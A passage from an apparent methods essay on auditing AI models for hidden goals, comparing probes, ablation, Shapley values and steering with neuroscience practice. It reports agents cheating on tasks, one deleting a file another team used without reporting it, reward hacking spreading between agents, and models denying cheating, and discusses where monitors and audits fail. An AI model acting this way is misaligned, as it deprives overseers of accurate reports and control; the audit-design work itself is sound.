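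The case for the dictum is that neurons probably combine the signals they receive through something like a weighted sum. If so, a linear classifier can stand in for a neuron further along, and the brain can use any information the classifier can decode. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will exploit any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain can't or doesn't use. The retina, for instance, carries all the information available to the visual system, but not in a form that later cells can easily use.

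Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy can misidentify which one specialises in a feature. Most cells in V5/MT+, the area known to specialise in motion, respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. Later work traced the difference to a bias in how the early visual areas respond to certain directions, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

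A failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In monkeys, researchers could not decode face identity from fMRI patterns in certain areas, although single-cell recordings showed that those areas represent identity strongly. Successful decoding can also mislead researchers about how a brain stores information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This worked because the two forms correspond, so a decoder built on one can succeed when the brain uses the other.

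One response is to check whether decoding predicts behaviour. When people judged shapes in a scanner, researchers could decode the shape's category from two visual areas. In one of them, decoding worked only on trials where the person answered correctly, which suggests this area guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but not proof, because the information in an area may only correlate with what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer studies that use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people took longer to categorise an object when its activity pattern was close to the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts.

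### Probes that read what a model ignores

AI researchers can train a network on a task that doesn't require a piece of information, then test whether a probe can still decode that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small networks that classified whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary sentences. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each network's activations.

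For one network design, the probe identified tense correctly 82.79 per cent of the time in the network whose task did not require it and 82.93 per cent of the time in the network whose task did. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Someone with only these figures could not tell which network needed tense. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a separate comparison, starting the same design with random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, still above chance.

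These networks were tiny by present standards, but the conclusion still holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing later in the model uses. An auditor should expect such leftovers in any language model, because its activations depend on the text it receives. If the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, a probe can probably recover that fact even if the fact doesn't affect the model's behavior.

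Researchers have proposed several controls for probes, and each rules out a different mistake. The first is crediting the model with something the probe learned by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo has no information about these tags, so the probe has to memorise them.

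| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good at parts of speech, but the neural network does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, probes for one simple task were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

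A second mistake is to attribute a difference to the model's internal state when it is already visible in the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training by comparing its activations on two sets of questions. It requires a random-label control and a comparison with the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets. A deception probe needs the same comparison with a surface classifier, since honest and dishonest transcripts may differ in length, tone or vocabulary.

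Some controls are weaker than they look. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests a probe that separates test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC of at least 0.7. It then replaces the probe's direction in activation space with random directions, which score about 0.5. But a random direction is as likely as its reverse, and if one scores 0.6 the other scores 0.4, so the average has to be close to 0.5 whatever the activations contain. The only informative result is the narrow spread of scores around 0.5, which shows that the probe's direction is unusual. It doesn't show whether that direction separates the prompts by whether they are tests or by their format.

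None of these controls shows that a model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2021) removes a property from a model's representation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In BERT, another early language model, a probe's accuracy in reading a property was not correlated with the property's importance to the model's task.

### The dead salmon

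Before asking whether a system uses some information, a researcher has to establish that the information is there. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, using a significance threshold of 0.001. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

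At that threshold, a voxel with no real activity passes 1 time in 1,000, so chance should produce about eight "active" voxels among 8,064. Getting 16 is not very surprising, because false positives tend to come in clumps when neighbouring voxels share noise and researchers smooth the data, as they usually do. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would produce about 130 false positives.

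Researchers commonly correct for this in two ways. One is to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole set of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 130,000 voxels turns 0.05 into about 0.0000004. That is usually too strict for fMRI, because neighbouring voxels are not independent. The other way is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Bennett and colleagues tried both kinds of correction on the salmon, and no active voxels remained, even with the limits relaxed to 25 per cent.

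Every major fMRI software package already included these corrections. But in their later full paper, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant studies published in the journal NeuroImage in 2008 had used one, as had only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session. Bennett and colleagues suspected that many scientists were unwilling to risk losing their results.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

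Correction became much more common, but it did not make results consistent. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams received the same fMRI data from 108 people who had made decisions about gains and losses. All but one had published fMRI research before. The organisers asked each team to use an analysis corrected for the whole brain to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses set in advance, each about activity in a particular brain region.

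No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84.3 per cent for one hypothesis, 5.7 per cent for each of three others, and between 21.4 and 37.1 per cent for the remaining five. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent. At least four teams found a significant effect for every hypothesis, so a scientist who wanted a positive result could always have found a respectable analysis that produced it.

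Researchers also overestimated how often the effects would appear. In a betting market, team members predicted that 60 per cent of answers would be positive on average, and outside researchers predicted 69 per cent. Less than a third were positive.

Before each team applied its own threshold, the teams' brain maps agreed more closely than their final answers did. The organisers combined these maps and found support for four of the hypotheses, including three on which most teams had answered no. So a majority vote among analysts can be wrong when many of them each have weak evidence for the same effect.

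The study recommended sharing data, code and full maps, registering analyses in advance, and running several analyses on the same data (a "multiverse" analysis). It acknowledged that registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results but doesn't make two teams choose the same one.

The reforms have dealt fairly well with the false positives shown by the salmon study, but they have mainly just made disagreements like those among the 70 teams more visible. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how researchers think about correction, and the 70 teams all had to correct their results. Sharing has made disagreements easier to study. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reused the maps of 55 of the teams to test methods for combining results. But multiverse analysis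 assumes that every analysis in it is valid, and at least four teams had made modelling errors that reversed the pattern in some of their maps. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) ran 24 typical analyses on data from 1,080 people and still describes the root causes of the variation as an open question.

### Explanations of random networks

AI researchers have a better control than a dead fish. They can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which keeps its design but removes everything it has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this with BERT. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews into the random network, averages the activations over each sentence, and looks for signs of whether the review was positive. Several components of the activations correlate with the review's sentiment at the 0.05 level, and a simple probe predicts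 the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations come from uncorrected tests, as in the original salmon study, and according to the paper they probably wouldn't survive correction. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because even a random network turns different words into different numbers. Traces of words like "terrible" therefore survive the averaging, and the probe can learn what they mean from the labels.

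The paper surveys earlier research and finds similar failures with most of the field's main methods. Maps that highlight the parts of an input behind a decision can look just as plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Researchers have also found circuits in random networks and matched random networks to high-level algorithms that the networks don't carry out.

Sparse autoencoders, which produce the features that developers might list for an auditor, have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on ordinary and randomised versions of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. An automated system labelled the features, and in many settings the labels predicted the features' activity about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. However, features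 in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random models still mostly responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues add that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so its features may accurately describe something very simple.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the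 variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the features that were active most often. If real models behave similarly, a feature connected with a rarely active goal is among the most likely to be missing from the list.

### Testing against a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a direct test. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies, then calculates

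p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and explained about 45 per cent of the variance using only the word vectors at the model's input. Passing those vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

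The test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. BERT's early layers, for example, contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but most of it was already in the words.

A researcher can answer other questions by randomising only one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. Researchers already use such controls. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, compares trained networks with fully random ones and with versions that keep a single property of the trained weights.

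### Errors that statistics can't remove

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures into four types:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. This is underdetermination, as in the EEG example where three sources fed two electrodes.
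- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by reporting that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

Standard statistics deals with the first type, and comparison with random networks deals with much of the last. The paper calls underdetermination the deepest problem because neither method removes it. It affects probes because many different classifiers fit the same data, and it affects experiments that alter the network because a network may have several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself.

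Suppose, for example, that a detector is applied to the coding model whose goal may be either accuracy or its reviewer's approval, and that the detector's score rises whenever a test report contains a false statement. The detector might be responding to the falsehood or to the prospect that the reviewer will catch it. If reviewers catch every falsehood in the recorded sessions, both explanations predict the same scores. The effect probably wouldn't appear in random networks, which would rule out chance but neither of the two explanations. More sessions of the same kind wouldn't help. The auditor needs sessions for which the explanations predict different scores, such as one where the model makes a false statement in a report that nobody will check.

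The paper agrees that preferring the simplest explanation, as some critics would suggest, can rule out some explanations. But it gives an example of two equally simple explanations that mirror each other, so researchers have no reasonable basis for choosing between them. In that case, it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

### What an audit finding needs

Suppose a developer reports ten features that were more active when a model believed nobody was watching. One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 131,072 features, about the number of voxels in a human brain scan. If the developer tested that many features at the 0.001 level, about 131 would pass by chance, and the ten reported could all be among them. To take the finding seriously, an auditor needs a hypothesis fixed in advance, a comparison model and a stated error rate.

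The auditor can write the hypothesis without the developer. It should name the feature or detector, the two sets of transcripts, the size of the expected difference and how the activations will be summarised. This protects against selective reporting only if the developer hasn't already tried the alternatives. With 24 layers, five detectors and four ways of averaging, there are 480 versions of the same analysis, and about 24 would show an effect at the 0.05 level by chance. A developer who would rather find nothing could also choose a version without an effect. The auditor should therefore settle these choices before the developer computes anything, and ask how many versions the developer has already run.

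The auditor usually can't supply a comparison model. Someone with access to the weights has to randomise them, run the same transcripts through the randomised model and produce the same summaries. A random network is also too weak a comparison when testing for a hidden goal, since it can't even write a sentence. An earlier snapshot of the same model, from before the training that may have created the goal, would be more informative. Only the developer has one, so even an auditor with the full weights has to ask for it.

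A single snapshot also can't give an error rate with the formula above, because the smallest possible p is 1/2 when B = 1. Reaching p = 0.05 takes 19 random copies for one hypothesis and 179 for nine hypotheses with a Bonferroni correction. If the developer supplies a separate summary for each transcript, the auditor can shuffle the labels thousands of times without further help and see how often chance produces an equally large difference. The auditor can also train a classifier on the text of the transcripts and check whether adding the summaries improves its predictions.

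Shuffling labels measures only the risk of a chance finding, not how often a detector wrongly flags honest work. To measure that rate, the auditor can collect or write honest transcripts, but the developer has to run the model on them and hand over every score, including unfavorable ones.

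## Removing or changing parts to learn what they do

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, someone has to change the model. Neurologists have relied on brain injuries for this kind of evidence since 1861, when Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had been able to say little except "tan" and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back who spoke fluently but understood little of what they heard.

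### Why neurologists trusted lesions

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues argue in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) that lesion studies still provide stronger evidence than scans because they test which regions a task needs. Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison with a car's speedometer in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025). The speedometer's reading matches the car's speed but doesn't explain what moves the car. A lesion experiment would show that the speedometer doesn't move the car, because the car still drives with a broken one.

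One lesion is still weak evidence of what a region does. When damage to a region impairs task A but not task B, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) points out that the damage may have caused a general impairment. If A is the harder task, any damage might affect it first.

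A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to region b impairs B but not A. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both results. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* gives an example from 30 patients with damage to a nerve tract that links the language areas. One patient named 95 per cent of pictures correctly but repeated only 60 per cent of words. Another named 28 per cent of pictures and repeated every word. The two abilities must differ in some way, but both patients had damage to the same tract, so the result doesn't show that the abilities are located in different places.

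### How lesions mislead

Damage to a brain region may not visibly impair an ability that the region normally supports. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, explain that different sets of regions can support the same ability, in different people or in one person at different times. Patients also recover as surviving regions adapt, so a study may find a link between damage and a symptom soon after a stroke but miss it a year later.

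Damage to one brain region can also disrupt healthy regions that depend on it, an effect known as diaschisis. The Sprague effect, first described in cats, is an example. An injury to the visual cortex impairs vision, and a second injury, to the superior colliculus deep in the brain, partly restores it. Something must have been suppressing surviving circuits that could still support vision.

Some scientists concluded from cases like this that lesions can never prove a region necessary. Seghier and Price think lesions can do so if the effect is lasting and the same in everyone. But they prefer to call a region "critical", which means only that damage there affects processing and may cause symptoms at some point.

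Even a clean double dissociation can suggest the wrong parts. Some patients lose knowledge of living things and others lose knowledge of objects such as tools, which could mean that the brain has a separate store for each. *Hopfield neural network model for explaining double dissociation in semantic memory impairment* (Asakawa and Kyoya, 2013) describes another hypothesis, that the brain separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they are for. Suppose that recognising an animal uses eight visual features and two functional ones, and recognising a tool uses two visual and eight functional. Destroying the visual features leaves two of ten for animals and eight of ten for tools, and destroying the functional features does the reverse. This produces a double dissociation between animals and tools in a brain that has no store for either. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that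 artificial networks with distributed processing can produce double dissociations without separable modules.

Nor do separate parts guarantee separate functions. Béna and Goodman built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the share p of possible connections between them. The standard measure of structural modularity for these networks is

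Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules have no connections between them. The modules specialised only weakly even at values of Q above 0.4, where fewer than about 11 per cent of the possible connections between them were present.

### When either of two parts is enough

The simplest failure involves a system with two parts, A and B. Let v be the system's performance, from 0 (it can't do the task) to 1 (it does the task perfectly).

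| Parts left intact | v if either part suffices | v if the task needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either of two parts is enough to perform a task, removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who removes one part at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, even though the system can't perform the task with both removed.

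The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly, gives each part credit for its contribution in every combination. Imagine adding the parts to an empty system one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much performance rises when each part arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average rise:

γ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R))]

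Here n is the number of parts, R runs over all n! orders, and S_i(R) is the set of parts that come before part i in order R. If either A or B suffices, each adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each has a value of ½. The values always add up to the whole system's performance minus an empty system's, and a part that never makes a difference gets zero.

But the parts also get ½ each if the task needs both. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by calculating an interaction, which here is v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only). It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if the parts are redundant and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if the task needs both.

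The main drawback is cost, because n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Researchers therefore usually sample some of the orders and average over those.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared two ways of removing parts from a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. The researchers first removed each neuron and connection one at a time, as Jonas and Kording had done with the chip's transistors. They then removed them in many combinations to estimate Shapley values.

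Removing only neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score. But cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. So removing one of the neuron's 11 connections did far more harm than removing the neuron and all 11.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An inhibitory connection to itself normally keeps it quiet. Without that connection, a signal from one of the inputs drives neuron 0 so strongly that it overrides the other actions and the player freezes. If the researchers also cut the connection from that input, the player moves again, much as a second injury restores a cat's vision. Removing the whole neuron is also harmless, because nothing is left to freeze the player.

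With 1,000 sampled orders, the Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important and traced this to its self-connection. It also gave a large negative value to the connection from the input, which single removals had suggested was unimportant. These two results led Fakhar and Hilgetag to the right parts of the network, but they found the mechanism by looking at the neurons' activity.

Neuron 0 ranks first, although the intact network plays about as well without it. This can happen because a Shapley value averages a part's effect over networks with many other parts missing, so it doesn't predict what will happen if someone removes only that part from a working system. An auditor who wants that prediction should remove the part and test the system.

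### Real strokes and invented functions

To test lesion methods on human brains, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues mapped the damage in 581 stroke patients onto 41 brain areas (*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, 2024). They then chose one or two areas to control an imaginary ability and calculated the score each patient would have. If the two areas were redundant, for example, a patient lost the ability only if both were damaged.

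Four methods were then used to try to identify the chosen areas from the damage and the scores. Two examined one area at a time, either by correlating damage with scores or by comparing patients with and without damage there. The other two analyzed all the areas together, one by measuring how much worse a computer's predictions became without each area and the other by estimating Shapley values. The table shows the percentage of the 41 areas that each method correctly classified as involved or not involved.

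| Imaginary ability | Correlation | Damaged vs intact | Prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded by damage | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Redundant pair, all-or-nothing | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Redundant pair, graded by damage | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

When one area controlled an all-or-nothing ability, comparing patients with and without damage to each area always found the right one, but it also implicated about 21 of the 40 irrelevant areas. Strokes follow blood vessels, so they tend to damage neighbouring areas together, and a method that examines each area separately can't separate the one that matters from its neighbours. Adjusting for the size of the stroke raised accuracy from 48 to 71 per cent.

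The methods that considered all areas together also named many wrong areas for graded redundant pairs, although they gave those areas much less weight. Their scores are also somewhat inflated, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained these methods in two or three ways and reported whichever version was most accurate. A doctor who doesn't know the answer couldn't make that choice. An earlier comparison of 13 methods, which they cite, found no clear advantage for either kind.

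AI researchers can avoid the problem with blood vessels because they can remove any combination of parts. Redundancy is harder to avoid because there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by present standards, has 144 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and these alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

### Language models that compensate

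McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single layers of a language model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. They reported that when they disabled one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Other late layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect.

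In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that take over when others are removed. On sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours the name that fits ("Mary") over the repeated one ("John") by an average margin of 2.57. Three attention heads normally produce much of this preference, but removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

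Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first and then see which other heads matter more than before. This method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 94.1 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 40 per cent. The method therefore depends on already knowing the main components, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't know them.

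Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of self-repair, in which nothing switches on. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later component always subtracts 30 per cent of what the first adds, so together they add 7. Removing the first component takes away its 10, but the later component also stops subtracting 3, so the score falls by 7. Someone who expected a fall of 10 would think the model had repaired itself.

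They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by weakening the main signal in steps. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these were counterweights like the one in the example. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task fitted the same pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, researchers could find many compensating components before removing anything. But the main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

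Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero, a standard way to disable it, can send a signal instead of removing one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for a matching false one, with 4 as the neutral value. Zero is four times as far from neutral as 3 is, in the same direction, so setting the neuron to zero sends a strong "false" signal.

An auditor can check whether a lesion's effect is just general damage by comparing it with the effect of a random change of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model and finds that compensation depends on what the disabled block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. Even with this control, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) advises treating a lesion as a stress test rather than a description of what a component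 normally does.

The measured effect of removing a part also depends on the test. Fridriksson and colleagues cite findings that models can lose 40 per cent of their layers and keep their scores on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, while their predictions of ordinary text get steadily worse. So if a developer disables a feature linked to a hidden goal and nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because another component may have compensated or the feature may not have been necessary for that test.

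### Changing a concept inside the model

Researchers can also change a signal without removing the component that carries it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) combines lesions with steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to audit models for bias.

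They first used sentences with different associations to find a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to gender or race. For each test case, they left the attribute out of the prompt or made it neutral, removed what remained of it from the activations h, and added a controlled amount:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here ρ measures how much of the concept is already present, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and λ runs from −1 (for example, masculine) to 1 (feminine). The slope of the model's answers against λ measures how strongly those answers depend on the concept.

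The usual input-output test changes the prompt instead. In credit ratings by Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, this test showed a difference of less than 1 point between men and women, while steering showed a difference of 5 points. In criminal convictions by Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, changing the defendant's dialect made a difference of about 3 points, while steering towards "Black" made a difference of almost 20. On college admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly showed little bias, so steering doesn't always produce large effects.

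Cyberey and colleagues repeated both audits with other prompts and with a second steering direction.

| Test | Llama 3.1, bad credit ratings: women minus men | Saul-7B, convictions: Black minus white |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute stated in the prompt | −0.7 | −14.7 |
| Attribute implied by a name or dialect | −4.3 | +2.9 |
| Steering, first direction | −5.1 | +19.7 |
| Steering, second direction | −4.8 | +4.6 |

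The credit result is convincing because an independent test produced a similar one. When the researchers gave applicants names that belong only to men or only to women, Llama 3.1 showed nearly as much bias as it did under steering. A better input-output test could have found most of this bias without access to the model's internals. But the auditor would have had to choose the right names, since the measured bias fell to 1.3 points when the set included names for which up to 10 per cent of the people with the name are of the other sex.

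The result for Saul-7B is much less certain. Steering along either of the two directions suggests that the model convicts Black defendants more often, but one effect is four times as large as the other, and stating the defendant's race has the opposite effect. The figures in the table also aren't strictly comparable, because a prompt test measures a gap between groups, while steering measures a slope whose size depends on how the researchers scaled the direction.

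Steering isolated gender well. The influence of other facts, such as credit history, changed by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers inserted names. But the method assumes that the model represents the concept as a single direction, which isn't true of every concept.

An auditor could use the same method on the coding model that may want either accuracy or its reviewer's approval. The auditor would find the direction for "somebody will check this report", turn it down and count the false reports. If they became more common, the model's honesty would depend on expecting a reader. The auditor has to suspect this first, though, and the result wouldn't show whether the model seeks approval or has only learned a habit of being careful around reviewers. (AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours that a later section describes, includes steering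 among its tools.)

### What an auditor can change through an API

An auditor with only API access can't disable a model's components or steer its activations, but can run experiments by changing the prompt. If two prompts differ in one detail and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, that detail caused the difference. This is better evidence of influence than a probe's result.

Detecting small effects takes many queries. If a model answers yes about half the time, an auditor needs roughly 1,600 answers to each version of the prompt for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 39,000 for a 1-point difference. An auditor who can see the model's output probabilities needs considerably fewer.

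The experiment isolates the effect of the wording, not of the concept. A name can suggest age and social class as well as gender, and a model may infer gender from other details that the auditor left unchanged. The experiment also doesn't show the process inside the model by which the wording affected the answer.

Clues in a prompt can also be redundant. Suppose a model promotes a certain company whenever its prompt indicates that the user is a business, and either the system prompt or the user's email address is enough to indicate this. Deleting only one of these clues won't change the model's behavior. With ten possible clues, an auditor can test all 1,024 combinations and calculate exact Shapley values. But this works only for clues the auditor has thought of and can edit, and the developer may control the system prompt.

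Some developers also let auditors fine-tune a model. Cyberey and colleagues cite research in which tampering with weights or activations helped predict how badly a model could behave under hostile prompts. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it isolates very little. A model that starts sabotaging code after fine-tuning may already have had that tendency, or may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples.

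To help tell these explanations apart, the auditor can give the same training to a comparison model, ideally an earlier snapshot of the suspect model from before the suspected goal could have formed. If both models start sabotaging code, the new examples probably taught them to. If only the suspect model does, it probably had some tendency that the comparison model lacked, though it may just have learned faster.

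## Inferring goals from behaviour alone

An auditor who can only query a model can measure how often a behaviour occurs in particular scenarios, but needs further assumptions to infer a goal from it.

### What queries can establish

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, is an example of purely behavioural evidence. One of its benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged across the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

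Of the 20 models that Gray Swan ran on this benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. The gap is a solid finding about these scenarios and doesn't depend on any theory about either model's goals.

The averages are less useful for working out why a model cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1 per cent. A model would score about that if it cheated in one run out of 25 whatever the task, or if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second pattern would suggest that something in that scenario triggers the cheating. An auditor interested in goals can check for this pattern because Gray Swan publishes its results by environment. The averages are also imprecise because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

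Cheating rates can also change greatly with the conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt. The overall cheating rate was 33.0 per cent with no instruction against cheating and 8.5 per cent with the strictest instruction, although four models cheated more when told not to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) placed agents in networks of 256 where they could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An audit that included only agents with honest neighbours would have produced the lower figure.

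Inferring goals from behaviour also depends on noticing the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search its records of agents' work for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Asking the model under test is even less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models AISI tested on cyber tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

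### Neuroscientists' case for studying behaviour

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argued that neuroscientists paid too little attention to behaviour and were too quick to record and manipulate neurons before working out what the animal was doing. In Marr's terms, these researchers were looking for an implementation without knowing the computation. Jonas and Kording had a similar difficulty with their chip, because they could have searched for adders only if they had known that it added.

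One example is the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease, who can move fast but do so less readily than healthy people, as if they were more sensitive to effort. Researchers found this by testing the obvious explanation, that patients can't move quickly without losing accuracy. They asked patients and healthy people to keep reaching for a target until each had made a set number of movements at a required speed. The patients were as accurate as the healthy people at that speed, but they needed more attempts to reach the quota.

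The researchers learned something close to a motive without measuring anything in the brain. They could do this because they started with two explanations, inability and reluctance, and chose a task for which the two predicted different results. Auditors can design tests in the same way. But Krakauer and colleagues wanted scientists to study behaviour before neurons, not instead of them, so their argument supports careful behavioural tests without implying that such tests are sufficient.

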